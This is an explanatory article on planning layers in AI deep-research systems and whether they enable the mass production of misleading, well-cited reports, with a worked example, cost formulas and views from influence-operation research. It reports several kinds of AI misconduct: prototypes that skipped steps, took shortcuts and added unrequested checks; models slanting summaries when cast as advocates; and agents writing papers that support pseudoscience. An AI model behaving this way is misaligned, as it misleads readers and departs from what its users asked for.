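# Planning layers for language models and the mass production of misleading content that appears well sourced

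## What counts as misleading content backed by evidence

A planning layer is the part of an AI system that holds an explicit plan and determines which steps a language model carries out, in what order and on what material. Under a typical plan, the system splits a question into smaller ones, searches the web for each, collects passages, drafts an outline, writes the text and adds citations. Some developers write the plan as code or in a fixed format with named steps, inputs and outputs (a program-like plan), so that they can reuse it on new subjects. The best-known systems with a planning layer are the "deep research" products of companies such as OpenAI and Google, which write long reports with citations. Most people use them for honest work, but somebody could use the same technology to mass-produce misleading reports that look carefully researched.

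### Language models, retrieval and citations

A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the most likely next word from statistical patterns in its training text. This procedure doesn't check whether a sentence is true, and Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, expects errors to persist for as long as models work this way. With retrieval, the system fetches documents from the web or a database and adds passages from them to the model's input, so that the model can use and cite them. This generally improves accuracy, but faults in the documents can carry over into the model's output. In February 2025, Google's AI Overview, the generated summary that appears above many search results, drew on a real source, an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers, and presented it as fact.

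When a human author cites a document, a reader can infer without opening it that the author has probably looked at it, and that anyone who checks it can expose a false claim about it. A language model can produce the same citation without having had the document in its input, and it has no reputation to lose. Readers seem to trust its citations anyway. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people put questions to a chatbot and rated its answers, which came with no citations, one or five. Citations raised trust, even when the researchers had drawn the links at random from other people's questions, and five raised it no more than one. Participants checked the links in fewer than 10% of the answers that had any, even though hovering over a link with the mouse counted as a check. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025), a larger experiment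 with 4,927 US participants, also found that reference links increased trust.

People trusted random links less than relevant ones in the first experiment, but invalid references did as well as valid ones in the second. One possible reason for the difference is that a link taken from someone else's question often looks out of place at a glance, while an invented reference can look exactly right.

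Outside the laboratory, people check even less. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, followed the browsing of 900 US adults through March 2025 and found that they clicked a cited source in about 1% of visits to pages with an AI Overview. Most of the summaries (88%) cited three or more sources, according to Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*. People may be more careful with a twenty-page report they have asked for than with a short search summary.

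### Misinformation, disinformation and honest error

Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the intention behind it. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems*, a survey by Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026), uses the word in this broad sense, and so does Shao. The Council of Europe's *Information Disorder*, however, uses it only for falsehoods that people share without meaning harm. Disinformation is false or misleading content that somebody spreads to deceive.

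Misinformation and disinformation differ in whether someone intends to deceive. A language model that attaches the wrong figure to a source has no such intent, so its error counts as misinformation if it misleads. The same paragraph becomes disinformation if someone who knows it is wrong publishes it to deceive. Such material is easy to obtain. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) reports that research agents working on ordinary tasks often write oversimplified conclusions that their cited evidence does not support. An investigator who has only the text often cannot tell whether it was published carelessly or to deceive.

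Yi (2026), in *RCMN*, measures how misleading a message is by the gap between the interpretation it encourages and the interpretation the evidence warrants, whether or not its individual sentences are true. Some inaccurate content is therefore not misleading. Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, a study by a British fact-checking charity and the University of Westminster, examined 112 AI-generated or AI-altered items, including false chatbot statements, and judged 18 to be only narrowly inaccurate, meaning that they contained an error but left no substantively false picture. A message can also mislead without stating anything false, for example by leaving out relevant facts. Yi sorted 2,052 misleading claims, most of them from US fact-checks, by how they misled. Outright fabrication or alteration accounted for 16% and omission or selective presentation for nearly 18%, while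 unsupported inference and exaggeration were each more common than either. These shares are weak evidence about public debate as a whole, because fact-checkers chose which claims to examine, but they suggest that a search for fabrications alone would miss most misleading content.

### Three kinds of false support

A text that looks well supported can be unsound in three ways. It can cite a document that does not exist (an invented source). It can cite a real document that does not say what the text claims it says (an unsupported citation). Or it can report real documents correctly, but choose or frame them so that the text as a whole is misleading (selective evidence).

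An invented example shows all three. Suppose that a town called Aldermere makes its buses free for a year, and that the council counts vehicles on the six roads into the centre before and after. The daily total goes from 40,000 to 39,600, a fall of 1%, in a town where the total commonly moves by 2% from one year to the next. Traffic falls by 10% on Station Road and by 8% on Mill Lane, and rises by about 3% on each of the other four roads. Bus journeys go up by 30%, but most of the new passengers tell the council's survey that they used to walk or cycle. The council publishes all of this in one evaluation. A fair summary would be that the scheme filled the buses and had no detectable effect on traffic. A writer who wants to conclude that free buses cut traffic has these options:

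| Kind of false support | Sentence in the report | What a check finds |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source | "A study by the Institute for Town Transport found that free buses cut Aldermere's traffic by 18%." | There is no such study and no such institute. |
| Unsupported citation | "The council's evaluation found that free buses cut the town's traffic by 10%." | The evaluation exists, but the 10% belongs to Station Road alone. |
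| Selective evidence | "After the buses became free, traffic fell by 10% on Station Road and by 8% on Mill Lane, and bus journeys rose by 30%." | Every figure is correct. The town's total, the other four roads and the survey are missing. |

**Invented sources.** Fabricated references are older than AI, as *GhostCite* (2026) points out, but language models produce them with unusual ease because academic references follow rigid templates that a model can fill with plausible names. The usual way to expose one is to look for the document. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) looked for the web addresses cited by ten search-equipped models and deep research systems, mostly of the 2025 generation. It counted an address as invented if it led nowhere and the Wayback Machine, which stores old copies of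 web pages, had no trace of it. Between 3% and 13% of the addresses had probably never existed, though the archive is incomplete, so a few real pages may have been counted. The two deep research systems together did worse than the simpler search tools (10.7% against 4.8%), but they differed widely. Google's rate was 13.3%, while OpenAI's was only 3.5%, so long planned reports evidently do not have to contain many invented links.

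**Unsupported citations** link to a working page on the right subject that does not support the claim, so the reader has to find the relevant passage and compare it with the claim to notice the problem. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) measured working links, relevance and support separately for 14 models that wrote cited reports from web searches. Among the leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to relevant pages, but the page supported the claim in only 39% to 77% of cases. The test was strict, since a claim also failed if the automated judge was uncertain. When the researchers raised the limit on tool calls (single actions such as a search) from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, although the links still worked.

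Human authors make the same mistakes. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of medical papers in which about 25% of citations misreported their source, and roughly half of those errors were major. A wrong attribution is therefore weak evidence that a machine wrote the text, and even weaker evidence of deceit. Liu and colleagues also divide such errors into nine types. The sentence about Aldermere in the table is an over-generalisation, because it applies a finding about one road to the whole town. If the writer had added that the scheme cleaned the air, which the council never measured, the error would be one of partial evidence, because the source would support only part of the sentence.

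**Selective evidence.** The third sentence in the table contains nothing false, and a whole report could consist of sentences like it. A checker who opened every citation would pass every sentence. The checker has to know what the writer left out to see the problem.

*The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) describes how a conservative German newspaper reported a poll about the public broadcaster ARD. Half of the respondents considered ARD's programmes politically balanced, and 22% thought they leaned left. The article left out the 19% who thought they were conservative.

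The classic industrial case is tobacco. In 1954 a committee set up by US tobacco companies sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy-makers a pamphlet that emphasised research favourable to the industry. In *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) modelled this tactic mathematically and called it selective sharing. In the model, scientists compare a familiar treatment, which works half the time, with a new one that works slightly more often. Policy-makers start out sceptical of the new treatment and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. A propagandist passes on to them only the genuine results that happen to favour the familiar treatment.

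Chance alone produces misleading results. If the new treatment works 55% of the time and each study covers ten patients, about one honest study in four will show fewer than five successes. In many settings of the model, the scientists settled on the truth while the policy-makers became nearly certain of the opposite. The policy-makers were harder to fool when they listened to more scientists directly. A warier reader might do better than they did, since they took the propagandist's selection at face value and could count the same result twice.

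Two recent experiments apply the idea to language models. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave 12 model configurations three favourable and three adverse facts about a decision, asking once for a neutral summary and once for a summary written in the role of an institution with something to promote. The models rarely dropped the adverse facts, but they tended to move the favourable ones forward and soften the wording of the rest, so that a cost of $8,900 might become "just $8,900". The scores don't measure how far a reader would be misled, but they show that a summary can be distorted even when it is accurate and complete.

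Well-sourced content can mislead without anyone intending it to. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Search Shapes Conclusions* that "a well-cited report can still reach a misleading conclusion" when early results steer later searches. They had two models search fixed sets of medical studies, with the supporting studies ranked first in one run and the opposing studies first in another. The same studies were available in both runs, but the average of what the models read differed by about 0.24 on a scale from −1 (all evidence against) to +1 (all evidence in favour).

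### What "at scale" can mean

Scale most plainly means more texts for the same money, and Wei and colleagues list the falling cost of fluent, authoritative-sounding prose among the main changes that language models have brought. More texts achieve little if nobody reads them. Scale can also mean more languages, and translation and local adaptation can bring a claim to readers whose own fact-checkers have never dealt with it. A program-like plan ought to help most with covering more subjects, because the steps that produced a report on buses in Aldermere could run again on a cycle lane in the next town, with new searches and citations.

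Scale can also mean many texts that agree with one another. Ten articles on ten websites, all worded differently but giving the same Station Road figure, look like ten confirmations, yet they all rest on one count of one road. The effect should be strongest in a data void, a subject with so little reliable material online that a few planted pages can dominate the search results. Aldermere's buses would be such a subject. Planted pages also make the kinds of false support harder to tell apart. If the Institute for Town Transport had a website that carried the 18% study, as the false research institutes that came to light in 2026 had websites and publications, the source would exist and the citation would be accurate. A checker would then have to ask who was behind the institute.

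### Two literatures that rarely meet

Two bodies of research bear on the worry about planning layers. Researchers who study planned text generation typically give a system an honest task and count its mistakes, as Rao, Onweller, Xiao and their colleagues do. Others study influence operations (organised attempts to shape opinion, usually while hiding who is behind them) and the wider use of language models to deceive. Wei and colleagues cover many such uses, from invented personas to poisoned search collections, and mention some work on fake news that draws on retrieved documents. Studies that use a full planning system to deceive and measure what the planning contributes are very hard to find, so most of the evidence on the danger comes from related cases.

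*PseudoBench* (2026) comes close. It gives pseudoscientific ideas to seven automated research systems and grades the papers they write. Its original instructions pushed the systems to support the ideas. Under neutral instructions, the papers kept their quality but scored 54.5% lower on persuasiveness. Even then, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote papers supporting pseudoscience for 51.5% of the items. The comparison changes the instructions but not the systems' planning, so it cannot show whether the same model would have done as well without a plan.

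## How a planning layer turns a question into a cited report

The ways a planning layer could aid deception depend on what it does in ordinary use. Without one, a language model determines the content, order and length of a text as it writes. A planning layer sets some of these in advance, in a plan that a person can read and edit.

### Plans made of questions and answers

Researchers had built text generators around plans for decades, but they disagreed about what a plan should look like. In *Conditional Generation with a Question-Answering Blueprint*, Narayan, Maynez and colleagues (2022) proposed an ordered list of questions and answers, which they called a blueprint. The blueprint for a short encyclopedia entry on the Shelby Mustang, a sports car, has four question-answer pairs, including who built the car from 1969 to 1970 (Ford) and what year the fifth-generation Ford Mustang came out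 (2005). The questions determine what the text will cover and in what order, and the answers supply the facts.

No collection of texts with such blueprints existed, so the researchers worked backwards from existing summaries. A question-writing model produced many candidate questions for each summary. The researchers discarded questions that a model answered differently from the original answer, and kept at most one question-answer pair per claim. They then trained a summarising model on the source documents, blueprints and summaries.

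A model conditions its output on a text when it uses that text to predict the next word. Narayan and colleagues tried three ways of conditioning a summary on a blueprint. Their end-to-end model writes the whole blueprint and then the summary, so every word of the summary depends on both the blueprint and the source documents. The multi-task model saves space by putting only the answers before the summary and producing the questions separately. The iterative model plans one sentence, writes it, and then plans the next.

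To measure factuality, the researchers had a separate model judge whether each sentence followed from the source documents. On encyclopedia entries compiled from web pages, 64% of the iterative model's sentences passed, compared with 56% for a comparable model without a plan. On summaries of television transcripts, the figures were 21% and 8%. The gain was smaller on answers to search queries, from 82.5% without a plan to 84.8% with the iterative model.

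Planning did not always help. On all three datasets, fewer sentences passed when one stage wrote the blueprint and a later stage wrote the summary than when there was no plan. The first stage produced poor blueprints, and the summaries inherited their faults. On search queries, judges also ranked the unplanned model's answer best more often (49% of cases) than the iterative planning model's (30%).

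The clearer benefit was control. Without retraining the model, a user can shorten the text by deleting pairs from the blueprint or change what it is about by changing a question. The researchers also automated one kind of edit, removing every pair whose question the source documents could not answer. For the television transcripts, this raised the share of supported sentences from 21% to 24%, though the text lost a little content.

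*Text-Blueprint* (Huot, Maynez and colleagues, 2023) turns the method into a web tool. When a user asks why the sky is blue, the tool retrieves documents, drafts a blueprint and lets the user choose which question-answer pairs to keep. Depending on that choice, the same documents can produce a summary about blue skies alone or one that also covers orange sunsets. The first pair in the draft was wrong, but its answer appeared in the documents, so a simple automatic check would probably have accepted it. A person could spot the error and remove the pair, but could just as easily remove a correct but unwelcome pair, and the finished summary would not show that anything had been removed.

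### Tying each question to a passage

A blueprint lists what a text should cover, but readers also need to know where each statement came from. *Learning to Plan and Generate Text with Citations* (Fierro, Amplayo and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that plans for both. It starts with a query and about ten retrieved passages. A question-writing model lists questions that each passage could answer, and the system keeps five per passage. The main model plans its answer by copying questions from these lists, then writes it with citations. Because each copied question belongs to a known passage, the plan records where the evidence for each sentence should be.

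The researchers compared this version with one that made up its own questions and one that had no plan. People checked 50 answers from each version and found that the cited passages fully supported 58% of sentences when the model copied its questions, 49% when it made them up and 47% when it had no plan.

A passage doesn't always support the sentence written to answer a question about it. When the researchers left out the written citations and instead cited the passage linked to each sentence's question, the share of sentences that passed an automatic support check fell from 74% to 64%. On new sets of questions, the version that wrote its own planning questions had better-supported citations than the ChatGPT of 2023 but scored lower on correctness. This may be partly because ChatGPT had received worked examples from those sets and the planning model had not.

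### From summaries to research systems

These early systems summarised passages that a search tool had already found. Deep research products, which Google introduced in December 2024 and OpenAI and Perplexity in February 2025, also use the plan to decide what to search for. *Deep Research*, a survey by Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), divides the work into four stages: query planning (splitting the question into smaller ones), information acquisition, memory management (storing findings and discarding those no longer needed) and answer generation. Most systems repeat this cycle several times before they finish.

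The structure of the plan affects what a system can find. A parallel plan lists all the smaller questions at once, which is fast, but the system can't revise the list as it learns more. Some questions also depend on the answers to others. For example, searching for how attendance changed in the districts that moved their school day works badly before the system knows which districts those are. In a sequential plan, the system uses earlier answers to write each new question. In a tree-based plan, it explores several lines of inquiry and drops the weak ones.

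Systems also differ in how much they let the model decide. Some follow a fixed procedure, while others let the model choose each action as it goes, so the plan may change many times during a run.

### A strategy turned into code

Universal Deep Research, a prototype from the chip company Nvidia, is near the fixed end of this range. Most research products accept only a question. This one also takes a strategy, which the user writes in ordinary language as a numbered list of steps (Belcak and Molchanov, *Universal Deep Research*, 2025). A run has two phases.

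In the first phase, a language model converts the strategy into a single program. It receives a list of the functions and code structures it may use, and it must precede each block of code with a comment naming the step the block carries out. The program takes the research question as its input, so the same strategy can work for many questions.

In the second phase, the program runs in an isolated environment and controls every step. It calls the search tool and stores the results in named variables. It calls the language model only for local tasks, such as proposing search phrases, summarising a text, ranking results or extracting a fact. Each call involves a limited piece of text, so the model never has to process the whole investigation at once. A context window of 8,000 tokens (word fragments) was enough for every workflow that Belcak and Molchanov tried.

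The researchers chose this design partly for reliability. Earlier versions put the whole strategy into a model's instructions or converted each step into code separately. Those versions skipped steps, called the model at the wrong moment and added checks nobody had asked for. Even when a model converted the whole strategy at once, it took shortcuts until the researchers required the comments. Cost was another reason, since running the control program on an ordinary processor is far cheaper than having a language model make the same decisions. The researchers also wanted users to be able to audit a run by reading the code, following its progress messages and comparing the report with the stored variables. These reasons are plausible, but they rest on experience building the prototype, and the paper reports no measured comparison with other designs.

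The paper includes three sample strategies. The minimal one uses the model to generate three search phrases, runs three searches and has the model write a report from all the results, for a total of two model calls. The expansive strategy first picks two topics and then searches for up to two phrases on each. The intensive strategy searches in two rounds and bases the second round's phrases on the first round's results. After the last round, it makes an unnecessary model call to generate two more phrases, which no later step uses. The system cannot detect this mistake because it checks that the code runs but not that the steps make sense. The user cannot intervene during a run except to stop it.

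### Sections, stored evidence and numbered quotations

The simplest strategy gives the model all the search results at once and tells it to rely only on them. Systems built in 2026 tend to control more tightly how the model turns sources into sentences. Zhao, Long and colleagues (2026) developed one of the most detailed, *VeriTrace*, largely at the University of Cambridge.

VeriTrace represents a question as a network of topics, each with a list of things to find out. When a search returns a promising page, a model checks it for items on that list. For each finding, the model must supply a one-sentence answer, the page's address and a verbatim quotation of 200 to 500 characters. The system drops any finding without a supporting quotation and puts the rest into an evidence store, where each record is numbered and labeled with the list item it addresses. The model also scores each page for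 relevance, authority and other qualities, and the system may look for a better source if a score is low.

Writing then takes three steps, and each step leaves the model with less freedom:

1. An outline planner proposes the sections. It has the findings in front of it, along with an index of how many evidence records there are on each topic. If the evidence for a section is too thin, the planner drops the section instead of leaving a later step to pad it out.
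2. A section planner lists the points that each section will make and ties every point to between two and five evidence records. It works from the index and the summarised findings, without the quotations.
3. A section writer receives the points and only the quotations that belong to them, and turns them into prose with numbered citations.

Ordinary code then deletes any citation number that isn't in the section's plan. Similar code checks the plans. A run on how the world's wealthiest governments invest collected 594 evidence records and planned 52 points. In that run, the plan check removed a reference that a section planner had taken from outside its section's evidence.

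This procedure makes invented sources very unlikely, because each number leads back to a page that the system fetched. It protects less against unsupported citations, because the final check doesn't compare the sentence with the quotation. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that citations can still drift from their sources, and in a standard test roughly 70% of VeriTrace's citations were accurate. Selective evidence can pass every step, because the system numbers a one-sided set of quotations just as it does a balanced one.

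In *Towards Trustworthy Report Generation*, Yuan, Wang and Lei (2026) add a measure of confidence. Their system also has a planner, a researcher and a writer. As the researcher loops through reasoning, searching and reading, a trained component estimates how well the evidence so far supports the current conclusion. The estimate can fall when sources disagree or contain too little information, so it could warn readers about weak claims in a report that looks coherent. It would be less useful when the search finds only one side, because sources that all agree should raise the estimate.

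### A worked example: later school start times

Suppose a local newspaper wants to know whether later school start times raise attendance. In the plan below, code controls the run, as in Universal Deep Research, and the evidence is numbered, as in VeriTrace. The counts are invented.

| Step | What happens | Searches | Passages | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split the question | The model writes three smaller questions, each with a search phrase. Did attendance change? Did lateness change? What happened at similar schools that kept their old hours? | 0 | 0 | 1 |
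| Search | Code runs each phrase and keeps the first four pages, 12 in all. | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Read | The model reads one page at a time and copies out up to two passages. Code deletes any passage that it cannot find on the page and numbers the rest. | 0 | 18 copied, 16 stored | 12 |
| Outline | The model sorts the passages: eight on attendance, six on lateness and two on similar schools. A section needs at least three, so the last one goes. | 0 | 14 left | 1 |
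| Plan the sections | The model lists five points and ties each to two passages. | 0 | 10 chosen | 2 |
| Write | The model writes each section from its chosen passages. | 0 | 10 cited | 2 |
| Check the citations | Code removes any number that is not in the section's plan. | 0 | 10 cited | 0 |
| Finish | The model writes an introduction and a conclusion. | 0 | 10 cited | 1 |
| **Total** | | **3** | **10 cited** | **19** |

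Turning the plan into code takes one more model call beforehand, but only once, however many other questions the newspaper then runs through it.

The minimal strategy of Universal Deep Research would need three searches and two model calls for the same job, but it would leave no numbered passages for an editor to check. Depending on the models it used, VeriTrace averaged 47 to 59 searches and 212 to 264 model calls per report, took 41 to 65 minutes and cost between $0.63 and $1.96.

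In the example, the outline step dropped the topic of similar schools that kept their old hours because the search had found only two passages about them. Suppose those passages showed that attendance had risen by as much at these schools. The later start might then have had nothing to do with the rise, yet the finished report would omit this evidence. The rule prevented a padded section, but counting passages cannot distinguish a minor topic from a decisive one. A better plan would keep important evidence even when there is little of it, or at least include a sentence in the report noting that the search found little about these schools.

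### What the layer fixes and what it leaves open

When code controls the run, a planning layer can guarantee the order of the steps, such as searching before writing. It can also make coverage more even. VeriTrace, for instance, does not normally end a search while any topic still has no findings. But this check covers only the topics in the plan, which may have gaps. After 70 minutes, the system deletes any topics that are still empty and writes the report from the rest.

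Format is easier still, and it can make a weak report look strong. Belcak and Molchanov asked their system about the airspeed of an unladen swallow, a joke from a Monty Python film. It produced the three sections they had requested, including a technical analysis with wingbeats per second and two speed estimates. Every citation led to one of two pages, one on the website Know Your Meme and the other on the television channel Syfy's website.

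Repeatability depends on whether the system keeps its plan. *Incremental Open-Ended Deep Research with Structured Harness* (Chen and Bao, 2026) describes tests of a research system in which the model chooses its own steps. The system answered the same questions using the information available in successive years. When it started afresh each time, consecutive reports had almost no headings in common, scoring 0.04 on a scale where 1 means identical headings. When each report was stored as an outline, a set of sections and a pool of evidence, and the system updated those parts, the score rose to between 0.60 and 0.67. With open models, searches per report fell from about 45 to 18 and quality ratings stayed about the same. The tests changed the year but kept the question, so they provide little evidence of how well a stored structure would carry over to a new subject.

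A report can follow the requested format and cite its sources but still be wrong. Another sample report from Universal Deep Research covers US share prices on 24 April 2025, with the requested sections and a citation after nearly every figure. It says that the S&P 500 closed at 5,375.86, but later says that the index had left a market correction by rising above 5,481.05. Belcak and Molchanov attribute any such errors to the model misreading the search results, not to the results themselves. The model was Llama 3.3, from 2024, and a newer one would probably make fewer errors. But the strategy had no step that could have caught an error, and even a perfect reading would only have reproduced what the sources said.

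The layer doesn't ensure a fair selection of sources either. VeriTrace does more than most systems to address this, because it records contradictions between sources. But a model decides which of two conflicting claims stays among the active findings, and Zhao and colleagues concede that early search results can still bias a report. Xiao and colleagues produced the same effect by reordering medical studies. The plan's questions affect the selection even earlier. If the newspaper's plan had asked only about the benefits of a later start, the remaining steps would have run the same way. The code would have verified each quotation, and the report would have looked just as tidy.

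## Three views of the danger

The newspaper's plan for its school report would work just as well if the editor had chosen the conclusion beforehand. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. One view is that planning layers make mass deception easier. Another is that deceivers have always found it much harder to be read and believed than to write. A more hopeful view is that explicit plans help the people who check reports more than the people who fake them. These views can overlap. Someone might agree that planning makes misleading reports much easier to produce and still expect hardly anyone to read them.

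### Planning makes mass deception easier

A planning layer works the same way whether its user is looking for a conclusion or has already chosen one, and an editor promoting a chosen conclusion would pass every check in the school example. Many tools, including word processors, serve honest and dishonest users alike. People who worry about planning layers think these tools differ from word processors because they supply sourcing and consistency, which once took skilled staff.

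Such staff were hard to find, judging by the cases in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023). Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU, ran a news website called the Inside Syria Media Center. Some of its journalists were invented, but sympathetic publications unknowingly ran their articles, and some real news stories quoted the site's experts. Then the invented journalists began to plagiarise one another. An editor asked about the copying, got a strange answer and started to investigate. People linked to the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation known for its fake social media accounts, later hired real freelancers who did not know whom they were writing for, but this also failed because the freelancers looked into the publications.

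A language model can write a new article in seconds, so an operation no longer has to copy articles or hire outsiders to write them. A planning layer could add working citations and keep a long series of articles consistent. One plan can serve many subjects, so each new report costs only its searches and model calls. At VeriTrace's prices, a thousand reports would cost less than $2,000.

These reports might not have to be sound to persuade readers. Olejnik, in *Weaponising AI for political persuasion*, expects AI to influence beliefs by producing huge numbers of factual-sounding claims, and argues that the appearance of substance is enough. Few people open the sources that a text cites, which gives this argument some support. But Olejnik draws largely on experiments with chatbots that talk to voters, and a chatbot, unlike a report, can answer objections.

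### From GPT-3 to a forecast

The worry is older than planning layers. OpenAI's researchers noted when they presented the language model GPT-3 in 2020 that many kinds of misuse, including misinformation and phishing, had depended on people to write good enough text. They had been monitoring online forums where people discuss disinformation tactics, malware and fraud. They saw much discussion of misuse there after the release of the earlier model GPT-2 in 2019, but fewer experiments and no successful deployments after that. Professional threat analysts they consulted had noticed no change in the operations of state-backed groups.

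In 2020, the researchers thought language models might not yet be worth a large investment to such groups. Nobody had convincingly shown that the models produced better text than existing methods, and techniques for controlling what they wrote were at an early stage. The models were also unreliable. A disinformation bot that produced nonsense in only 1% of its posts would still need a person to filter them, which would limit how far the operation could grow. The researchers expected models to eventually become consistent and steerable enough to interest malicious users. A planning layer is one way to provide roughly the consistency and control that were missing in 2020, though better models provide some of both without a plan.

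In January 2023, Goldstein and colleagues from Georgetown University, the Stanford Internet Observatory and OpenAI published a forecast that drew on a workshop with 30 experts. They judged with high confidence that language models would be useful for influence operations, though they called the exercise speculative. They expected falling costs to attract more propagandists and allow larger campaigns. They also expected the text to sound more credible to foreign audiences and be less repetitive, which would make the campaigns harder to spot.

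The forecast divides the path from a model to a reader's beliefs into four stages. A propagandist needs something at each stage, and defenders can try to intervene there.

| Stage | What the propagandist needs | Example of a countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Model construction | A model that can produce realistic text | Developers build models that keep more closely to the facts |
| Model access | Regular and reliable use of the model | AI companies restrict what customers may do with it |
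| Content dissemination | Accounts, websites or other channels | Social media platforms and AI companies work together to identify AI content |
| Belief formation | An audience that the text can influence | Institutions run media literacy campaigns |

A planning layer changes the first stage most directly, because it gets more out of an existing model. Goldstein and colleagues foresaw something like it. Alongside new kinds of training, they described a "more prosaic path" in which propagandists combine models with ordinary software that makes up for the models' shortcomings, perhaps by chaining several smaller models together. The countermeasure in the table's first row would do little against selective evidence, because a report that selects its evidence can still be accurate in every sentence.

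Some organisations apparently want to build such combinations. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reports on leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese technology company that seems to use generative AI to mine social media profiles and write content for invented personas. The documents are better evidence of the company's ambitions than of its results, and they concern personas rather than reports with citations.

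Goldstein and colleagues also worked out when a model is cheaper than a human propagandist. Let *w* be the hourly wage, *h* the number of posts that a person can write in an hour, and *r* the number that a person can review in an hour. Let *c* be the cost of generating one post and *p* the share of generated posts that are good enough to use. A post written by hand costs *w/h*. A usable post from a model costs (*c* + *w/r*)/*p*, because somebody has to generate and review 1/*p* posts, on average, to get one that is usable. If *c* is negligible, the model is cheaper whenever

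*r/h* > 1/*p*.

For example, if one in five generated posts is usable, the model saves time as long as a person can review more than five posts in the time it takes to write one.

The same formula gives an estimate of how much time a planning layer could save. Suppose that a report takes ten hours to write by hand and one hour to review, and that half of the drafts from a simple prompt are usable. Each usable report then takes two hours of review, which is eight hours less than writing it by hand. A planning layer that made every draft usable would save only one more hour. But if only one simple draft in twenty were usable, each usable report would take twenty hours of review, twice as long as writing it by hand, and automation would be worthwhile only with the planning layer. The strength of the worry therefore depends on how well current models write long cited reports without a plan, which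 may soon change as models improve.

### Writing was never the bottleneck

The formula has no term for getting a text read. Suppose a report costs $200 to write by hand and $2,000 to get to its intended readers. Cutting the cost of writing to $2 would lower the total by only 9%. Sceptics think most influence operations are in roughly this position, and that no improvement in writing will change it much.

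Simon, Altay and Mercier gave an early statement of this view in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023). They consider the fears that generative AI will increase the quantity, quality and personalisation of misinformation, and call all three overblown.

On quantity, they argue that a larger supply of misinformation would spread further only if misinformation were scarce or if people wanted more of it than they could find. Neither seems to be true. Misinformation is plentiful and usually free, yet the average internet user sees very little of it, and a small group of very active users accounts for most of the consumption. These users have no better access to it than other people, but they tend to distrust institutions or to be strong partisans. Similarly, conspiracy theories are easy to find online everywhere but are more popular in more corrupt countries. People also have limited attention, so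 a new falsehood has to compete with everything else they might read.

Simon and colleagues' argument about the quality of misinformation applies closely to planned reports. They accept that a model could make a text look more scientific by adding references, and that such features have affected credibility in experiments. But they argue that misinformation producers could already have done this, and many chose not to. A scholarly tone can conflict with other aims, such as being easy to read or sounding like an ordinary person. Most people get their news from a few mainstream outlets and would never see the improved misinformation. Generative AI can also help reliable outlets. Because reliable content is so much more common, the appeal of misinformation would have to rise 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content to shift the balance toward misinformation.

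They respond to concerns about personalisation by arguing that generative AI does not improve the systems that deliver messages to chosen people, and that reaching people costs more than writing the messages. Even well-targeted political advertising usually has small effects. Simon and Altay later made the same case about elections in *Generative AI and elections*.

The claim that deceivers could already have added references is weaker for long reports than for short articles. Anyone can add a few footnotes to a blog post, but writing twenty coherent pages that cite real documents used to take days of skilled work. Some producers may have left out references because they were useless to them, or only because adding them took too much work. In the second case, easier sourcing could change what deceivers choose to write.

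DiResta, a researcher of influence operations who helped write the 2023 forecast, gives a more recent assessment in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026). Generative AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, according to DiResta, but whether the campaigns influence public opinion remains an open question. Iranian state propagandists have used Anthropic's model Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns, and a former editor-in-chief of the Russian outlet Sputnik Moldova has used it to produce articles in bulk. These examples show how propagandists use AI to produce material, but not whether the material changed anyone's mind.

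DiResta writes in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that "evidence of effort is not evidence of impact." In October 2022 Twitter released the posts of six covert networks that had targeted the US midterm elections, three linked to China and three to Iran. Of their 705,864 tweets, 592,333 (84%) received no likes at all, though the most successful drew 31,303 engagements. These were short posts from before the release of ChatGPT, and better writing might have helped some of them. It seems unlikely to have helped most, because the quality of the writing makes no difference to a post that nobody sees.

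DiResta also warns that exaggeration does harm. In 2026, X (formerly Twitter) announced that it had found roughly 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, some 200 of which had posted about American AI and energy policy. Politicians soon talked as if all 200,000 had been stirring up opposition to data centres. DiResta worries that such claims make it easier to dismiss the many Americans who do object to data centres. Simon and colleagues similarly warn that excessive alarm about AI can reduce trust in accurate news. DiResta still thinks platforms should remove networks that have failed to find an audience, because those networks may gain credibility over time.

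In *Cheap Tricks*, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) of the research company Graphika partially tested the forecast by comparing it with a set of well-documented influence operations that used AI. Production had become faster and larger, as forecast, but quality had not improved in the same way. The operations put out text with poor grammar, stiff synthetic presenters and websites built from generic templates, and measures of engagement suggested that they reached few real people. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy knew about the GoLaxy documents but had seen no compelling evidence of a large and sophisticated campaign like the one GoLaxy described.

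This fits the sceptical view, but the sample is biased towards it because investigators find careless operations more easily than careful ones. A campaign with good sources and tidy prose is therefore less likely to appear in such a comparison. Little of the material in the report resembles a planned, cited document. The operations show that some propagandists were settling for poor quality by 2025, but the technology may have allowed much better.

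### When reach matters less

The sceptical argument is strongest for mass audiences and applies less to a report that needs only a few readers. In Aldermere, perhaps a dozen councillors will decide whether the buses stay free, and they may well read a long document about it even if the average internet user would not.

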